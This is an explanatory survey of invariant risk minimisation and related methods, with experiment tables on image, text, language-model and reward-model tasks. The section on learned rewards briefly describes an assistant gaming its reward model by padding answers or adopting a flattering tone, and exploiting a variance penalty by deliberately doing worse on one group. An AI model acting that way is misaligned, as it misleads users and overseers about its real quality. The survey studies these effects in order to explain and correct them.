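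| Reliability of spurious and stable feature | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, with time as $Z$ | IRM, with the true halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% and 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 85% and 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 95% and 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 90% and 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 95% and 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

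EIIL improves steadily as ERM gets worse, and it helps most where the bias is severe. But where the stable feature is the better predictor, EIIL turns a mediocre model into one that is wrong five times out of six. ZIN stays within a point of IRM throughout because it compares data from different times instead of relying on a first model's mistakes.

Heterogeneous risk minimisation, which clusters the data, instead assumes that spurious features vary more between clusters than stable ones do. In the same experiment it scored about 50% in every setting, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it learned nothing useful.

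### Several spurious features and wrong labels

A first model's errors may expose only one of several spurious features. Suppose the landscape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures, a photographer's watermark in 80% and the animal's shape in 75%, all independently given the label. If the first model predicts from the landscape, its errors separate the pictures whose landscape agrees with the label from the rest. The watermark agrees with the label in 80% of pictures in both groups, so an invariant learner keeps it and predicts from it whenever the watermark and shape disagree. If another photographer later swaps the watermarks, so that they agree with the label in only 10% of pictures, accuracy falls to 10%.

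A first model that used both the landscape and the watermark would not solve the problem, because it would follow the landscape whenever the two disagreed and so make the same errors. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), whose UrbanCars photographs Fazla and Hashemi adapt for one test, reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others. Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Adult-Confounded each have one main planted cue, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle several shortcuts. ZIN's second condition allows a different split for each spurious feature, and the method keeps adjusting its split as the model changes. It could therefore find a split for the watermark after the model had stopped using the landscape, provided that $Z$ also reveals differences in the watermark.

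Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a first model's errors then include mislabelled examples. Suppose that 5% of bird pictures are mislabelled at random, and that the background suits the true species in 95% of pictures. If the first model uses only the background, half of its errors are mislabelled pictures and half are pictures with an unusual background. The bird agrees with the label in only 50% of these errors, compared with 99.7% of the other pictures, so an invariant learner would reject the bird as an unstable feature.

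Reweighting tolerates these wrong labels better, provided the errors are not weighted too heavily. Multiplying the weight of the errors by 9.5 gives the two sets equal total weight, and the bird remains a better guide to the label than the background. With perfect labels, the right factor would be 19, but using it here gives the mislabelled pictures as much total weight as the correctly labelled ones wherever bird and background match. The classifier can then do no better than guess on those pictures, which make up 95% of the data.

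Colored MNIST does not test this, despite its flipped labels. The colour is assigned after the labels are flipped, so the images a colour model gets wrong are no more likely than others to have a flipped label. In the experiment by Creager and colleagues, flipping more labels helped EIIL because it made the digit less reliable than the colour. *Learning from Failure* reached only 21.2% with flipped labels in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, whereas Nam and colleagues had reported good results on coloured digits without them. However, Nam and colleagues also used ten classes instead of two, so the flipped labels may not explain the difference.

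### Bias labels in the validation set

Choosing a penalty weight or a stopping time is part of learning from data, so the impossibility argument also applies to that choice. Validation examples from the same pool cannot show which feature is stable. Bias labels on those examples can supply this information because someone has already decided which attribute the model should ignore.

It is hard to measure how much this contributes. EIIL's gain over ERM on Waterbirds disappeared when Huang and colleagues tuned it on ordinary validation images, but they also used a different network and merged the balanced validation images into the data before training. Adding those images weakens the bias, which probably explains why their ERM baseline was 12.5 points higher than the original. The lost gain therefore overstates the effect of removing the bias labels.

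The illustration by Pezeshki and colleagues isolates the choice of stopping time, which changed an earlier method's result on Waterbirds by 11 points. However, the loss does not always eliminate a method's advantage. On Colored MNIST, EIIL was still 41 points ahead of ERM when Huang and colleagues tuned it on ordinary validation images.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their results give an "optimistic view" of invariant learning because of how researchers chose the settings. They suggest selecting a reference model that does much worse on validation data than on training data, if the validation data contain the kind of change the user expects. Such a validation set needs no bias labels, but it is effectively a second environment.

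Tables that compare methods can omit the use of bias labels for validation. Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL among the methods that use no bias labels even for validation, but the original results did depend on them. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires bias labels to define the groups.

One reply is to infer groups in the validation set too, as XRM does, and select the model with the best accuracy on the worst inferred group. This no longer needs annotation, but it still relies on the assumption. Suppose the images are split by whether their colour agrees with the label. A colour model scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, while a digit model scores 75% on both, so the rule selects the digit model. This is the right choice on Colored MNIST. The validation scores on MCOLOR are the same, so the rule selects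 the digit model again, but its accuracy falls to 10% at test.

XRM's groups nearly matched human annotations on the usual benchmarks, which is evidence that ERM often relies on the spurious feature there, as XRM assumes. But researchers built or chose many of these benchmarks because ERM relies on a known spurious feature, so the benchmarks favour methods that make this assumption.

### Environments built by someone who knows the bias

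Environment labels can also encode bias labels. For their IRM baseline on Waterbirds, Huang and colleagues used the known backgrounds to separate pictures in which bird and background matched from the rest. For SNLI, they trained a model on only the second sentence of each pair and used its confident correct and incorrect predictions to form the environments. This required no bias annotations for individual examples, but it did require knowing that the second sentence was the source of the bias. Huang and colleagues use these baselines to show how well IRM can do with nearly ideal environments, so the results don't show how well it would do with a record of where the data came from.

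Auxiliary variables can provide similar knowledge. In an experiment on CelebA, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling when it was correlated with gender. They withheld the gender labels from ZIN but provided up to seven other annotations, including blond hair, eyeglasses and high cheekbones.

| Method | Information used | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
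| EIIL | None | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN | Four annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven annotations | 67.3% |
| IRM | Environments based on gender | 75.0% |

ZIN gained almost 20 points over ERM without labels for the spurious attribute. But several of the annotations it used are related to gender, and someone had to provide them for every image. High cheekbones may also be partly an effect of smiling. If so, this annotation would break the method's first condition.

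The house-price experiment is a rare case in which nobody designed the environments around a known bias. Lin and colleagues divided the training period into five ten-year segments and used these as the environments for IRM. IRM had a lower average test error than ERM (0.446 versus 0.476) but a slightly higher error on the worst part of the test data (0.682 versus 0.670). ZIN, which learned where to divide the same period, reduced these errors to 0.334 and 0.482.

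## Invariance in language models and reward models

Text seems well suited to invariant learning because it comes from many sources, such as encyclopaedias, news sites and social media, and the source is often recorded. These sources are useful as environments only if the misleading cue varies between them.

### Natural and constructed environments

In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) consider a language model filling in the blank in "___ is the best doctor". Existing models give "he" a much higher probability than "she", although nothing in the sentence indicates gender. If doctors are mostly "he" in one source of text but not in another, the association is unstable and an invariant learner should drop it. If the sentence continues "she is great", "she" is the right word in every source, so the learner should keep the association between the two pronouns.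 Peyrard and colleagues conclude that the choice of environments determines which correlations count as spurious.

Natural divisions of text, such as genre, may not differ in the bias that IRM is meant to remove. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied this in *IRM When It Works and When It Doesn't*, using MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must detect contradictions. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker et al. found little benefit from treating MultiNLI's genres as environments. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

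A likely reason is that the bias comes from the annotators rather than the genre. Ravuru and Srivastava report that in MultiNLI the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If annotators tended to use "never" when writing contradictions, the word would be equally misleading in fiction and in travel guides, and comparing the two genres would not reveal the bias.

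### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut came about. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They froze this encoder and trained only a linear layer on top, by either ERM or IRMv1. The shortcuts arose in three ways:

- **The label produces the cue.** In book reviews, for example, the researchers inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test.
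- **A hidden variable influences both the label and the cue (confounding).** The inserted word misreported the hidden variable in 1% of texts in one environment, 10% in the other and all of them at test.
- **Selection creates the correlation.** The researchers discarded texts until an existing property, such as a review's star rating, matched the label in 70% and 90% of the remaining texts. At test it never matched.

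The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covered, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% and 67.2% | 41.7% and 79.8% | 14.7% and 72.8% |
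| Confounding | 50.1% and 63.8% | 24.4% and 69.9% | 62.2% and 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% and 72.1% | 75.6% and 83.6% | 20.9% and 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points, but it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on held-out texts from the training environments, where the shortcut still worked.

The results for confounding are less secure than the table suggests. Grunenwald and colleagues also compared four penalty weights at four levels of label noise, averaging over two strengths of the shortcut. Under confounding, ERM beat IRM at every penalty weight and noise level on all three datasets, although they write that IRM consistently did better. ERM scored at least 73.8% in all these tests, so the shortcut probably did it little harm.

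IRM's advantage in the same comparison depended on label noise. When the label produced the cue in news articles, ERM scored 80.7% without label noise and IRM, at the penalty weight used in the main experiments, scored 73.3%. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM reached 80.5%. A news article usually makes its topic clear, so without the added noise a classifier gains little from the inserted words.

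Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the gap between the environments. With no gap, IRM could not detect the shortcut and behaved like ERM. Even small gaps helped, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. They find this encouraging for real data, where differences may be subtle. However, a small gap also requires a larger penalty weight. On Colored MNIST, the penalty for a colour-only predictor scales with the square of the gap. At a gap of two percentage points and a penalty weight of 100, it would add only about 0.06 to the objective, while using colour instead of the digit lowers the loss by 0.28.

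Freezing the encoder makes the comparison clean but excludes the conditions in which IRM is most likely to fail. For the two-class tasks, the trained layer has about 768 weights and is trained on at least 70,000 texts, so it cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. Fine-tuning all of DistilBERT would make memorisation and the resulting vanishing penalty much more likely. The researchers also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on texts with the shortcut reversed, so the gains depend on access to such texts.

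### Gender and actor names

Two further tests used cues that the encoder had already learned in pretraining. Bias in Bios contains 397,000 short biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of cases in one environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data.

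Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. It rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five pairs whose professions the encoder represented most similarly, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for five pairs of very different professions. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

The link between gender and profession is real, but the researchers built the environments artificially from the gender annotations. They also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a more attractive cue. In a single run with six professions, ERM scored 70.6% with the correlation reversed, so it relied much less on gender when the professions were easier to tell apart.

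The other test, ActorCorr, replaced actors' names in 5% of film reviews, mostly putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The last two columns of the table show how many points of accuracy a model lost when a review contained the misleading name.

| Penalty weight | Overall test accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
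|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A light penalty reduced the influence of the names without reducing accuracy. At a weight of 100, the average drop was only 4.9 points, but the model had not learned to ignore the names. It still lost 14.8 points on negative reviews that mentioned Freeman, and it did better on positive reviews when they mentioned Sandler. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that the encoder associates the two actors with sentiment to different degrees, so one penalty weight cannot suit both. The form of the penalty may also contribute, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in IRMv1.

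### An invariant feature that is not a cause

In 2020, Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, applied IRM to detecting toxic comments from news sites. They built training environments in which toxic comments usually mentioned a particular demographic group and other comments usually did not. As on Colored MNIST, 20% and 10% of comments broke this pattern in the two training environments, and 90% broke it at test. The models were linear classifiers on fixed sentence embeddings. In a second version, the input also included whether the comment mentioned the group. The table gives test accuracy.

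| Group mentioned | ERM | IRM | ERM, told the group | IRM, told the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.8% |

Giving the models the group label lowered ERM's accuracy by 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3, which suggests that IRM relied less on the label. IRM's errors were also fairer. The average difference in error rates between comments that mentioned Black people and those that did not was 49.6 points with ERM and 29.8 with IRM. But IRM's accuracy was still far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a fully invariant model, even though they had used the test environment to choose IRM's settings.

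Adragna and colleagues then asked which stable feature IRM had found. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum is usually larger for longer comments. IRM scored 62.3% at test with sums, but with averages it scored 50.0% in both training and test environments, the same as guessing. They conclude that IRM had been relying on comment length.

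The penalty may instead have been too heavy, since a model that always gives the same answer also satisfies it. If length is the right explanation, IRM worked as designed, because length predicted toxicity equally well in both training environments. But length doesn't make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues warn that a rule based on length would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

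### Training a language model with competing heads

Peyrard and colleagues applied invariance to language modelling, where the label is a missing word. Their method adapts *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* to a pretrained model. The environments share the main body of the model, and each has its own output head as a classifier. Each batch of text comes from one environment and updates only the shared body and that environment's head.

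This takes hardly more computation than ordinary training and adds no penalty to the loss. In one experiment, the researchers continued training two pretrained models on 120,000 Wikipedia articles, half as clean text and half as full web pages with their HTML code, then tested them on clean text. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

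| Training method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| One head per environment, each predicting alone | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 3.79 |
| Averaged heads, updated in turn | 4.43 | 3.66 |

The invariant method did best on both models, but for RoBERTa, just giving each environment its own head achieved about 70% of the improvement. The experiment doesn't test generalisation to a new kind of text, because clean articles were one of the training environments.

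A second experiment used two environments that differed only in their use of gendered words. The invariant model was less biased than the ordinary one when the altered environment was less than about 80% the size of the original. When the environments were closer to equal in size, the two models were indistinguishable, probably because pooling the environments already balanced the data. Peyrard and colleagues also report better performance on new domains, but Grunenwald and colleagues describe the benefits as clearer in the controlled bias experiments than on broad, varied collections of text.

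### Length and tone in learned rewards

Length can also mislead a model that learns from human preferences. Developers of AI assistants commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model $r$ to predict the choice, using

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The assistant then learns by reinforcement learning to give answers with a high reward. If people prefer the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward for the longer one is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The assistant can then raise its reward by padding its answers. A confident or flattering tone could have the same effect.

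IRM could remove length as a cue only if the preference for longer answers differed between environments, such as groups of annotators. If every group chooses the longer answer 70% of the time, length is invariant, as it was for toxic comments.

Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns in the preference data of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, by applying the part of their method that searches for correlations. They did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. A model may not use a pattern even if it is present in the data. When they applied their full method to a sentiment classifier, they found no pattern that the classifier relied on, although the data contained correlations.

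Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought invariant learning into the reinforcement learning stage. They wanted an assistant to earn similar rewards on different groups of data, without anyone labelling the groups. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. A classifier divides the assistant's responses into two groups so that the groups' average rewards differ as much as possible. It is part of the critic, the network that estimates future reward.
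2. The assistant learns to increase its average reward while reducing the variance between the groups.

Reinforcement learning usually penalises the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour. The method relaxes this penalty for the harder group, so the assistant can change more where it does badly. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training and better results than with the standard algorithm, for both a general assistant and summarisation.

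The second step equalises reward, as the variance penalty of REx equalises risk, and it has a similar side effect. For two equally large groups with average rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the objective is

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} - \beta\,\frac{(R_1 - R_2)^2}{4}.$$

If $R_1$ is the higher reward and $\beta(R_1 - R_2)$ exceeds 1, the assistant can improve its score by doing worse on the first group.

The groups also may not correspond to different kinds of request, because the easiest way to make their averages differ is to put high-scoring responses in one group and low-scoring ones in the other, much as environment inference can split data by class label. The method then mainly gives more weight to low-scoring responses. It also takes the reward model as given. If that model favours long answers, padding all answers equally raises the reward without increasing the variance, so this invariance does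 not remove the bias.

### Making the reward model itself invariant

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to correct the reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) combines preferences from one domain with unlabelled examples from the domain where the model will be used. It tested for spurious rewards with a task of picking the odd one out of five foods. In the training domain, four of the foods might be fruits, so "choose whatever is not a fruit" always works. The same rule is nearly useless when four of the foods are vegetables.

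A reward model trained only on the first domain often did no better than chance (20%) in the second. The domain-invariant model learned the correct rule without preferences from the second domain. The test was small, with 100 examples and a planted shortcut. Unlike IRM, the method also needs examples from the new domain.

Another approach is to show the model directly which differences to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the loss for a reward difference $\Delta$ is

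$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. A length bonus of 0.85 would raise it from 0.69 to 0.78, so training on such pairs reduces the bonus.

In experiments with the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, every version with ties was more robust than one trained only on pairs that differed in real quality. Unlike IRM, the method can remove a bias that all annotators share. But a person or another language model must decide which differences are irrelevant, which is close to supplying bias labels. Changing an irrelevant property can also change an answer's quality. For example, shortening an answer can remove a necessary step. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) also addresses spurious correlations in preference optimisation.

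*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to IRM's original design. It tries to isolate bias-free hidden variables that reflect people's real preferences, then trains the reward model on those variables alone. The paper proves that this is possible under certain assumptions and reports more robust reward models on synthetic and text data.

### Truth as invariance

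In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, makes a much broader claim for invariance. Language models learn to predict the next word, so they favour statements that are likely given their training text. Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely events happen, as when someone wins the lottery, and a lie repeated often enough becomes a likely sentence.

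He proposes invariance as a better criterion, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible changes of perspective. Suppose a training set contains many repetitions of the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. By the standard of likelihood, a model trained on it would be right to answer "Berlin". A person who found the claim in one large source would reject it after seeing encyclopaedias, newspapers and teachers contradict it.

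Lopez-Paz acknowledges that evidence that IRM improved on ERM was limited. He blames this partly on difficult optimisation and partly on labels, which contain very little information. A classifier's output "waterbird" does not show whether it used the bird or the water. A language model can write out its reasoning, and if that reasoning mentions the water, the shortcut is visible. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which Lopez-Paz notes is not guaranteed.

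He sketches a test that a language model could apply when answering a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives. For a list of symptoms, they might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Ask it what is invariant across the answers, and give that as the final answer. If they have nothing in common, decline to answer.
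4. Optionally, train the model on the result.

Choosing perspectives raises the same problem as choosing environments. Using too many can make an answer so general that it is useless, like the predictor that always outputs zero, while using too few can miss an error they all share. Some correct answers also depend on context, such as whether an act is legal, so disagreement does not always mean that one of the answers is false.

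Perspectives generated by one model are not independent sources, which is a more serious limitation that Lopez-Paz acknowledges. If three independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong in only 0.8% of cases. If all three repeat the same text, they are wrong together 20% of the time. The test can therefore expose an answer that depends on how someone phrased the question, but not an error repeated throughout the training set. Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to detect such errors.

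Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with the full procedure, but researchers have tried parts of it. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model answers the same prompt several times and the majority answer is selected. This varies the random sampling but not the context. A related method, SelfCheckGPT, was designed to detect hallucinations, and another group had a model take on several personas to solve a task together. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced a "Model Council" in February 2026, and Lopez-Paz notes that using different models as environments would be similar.
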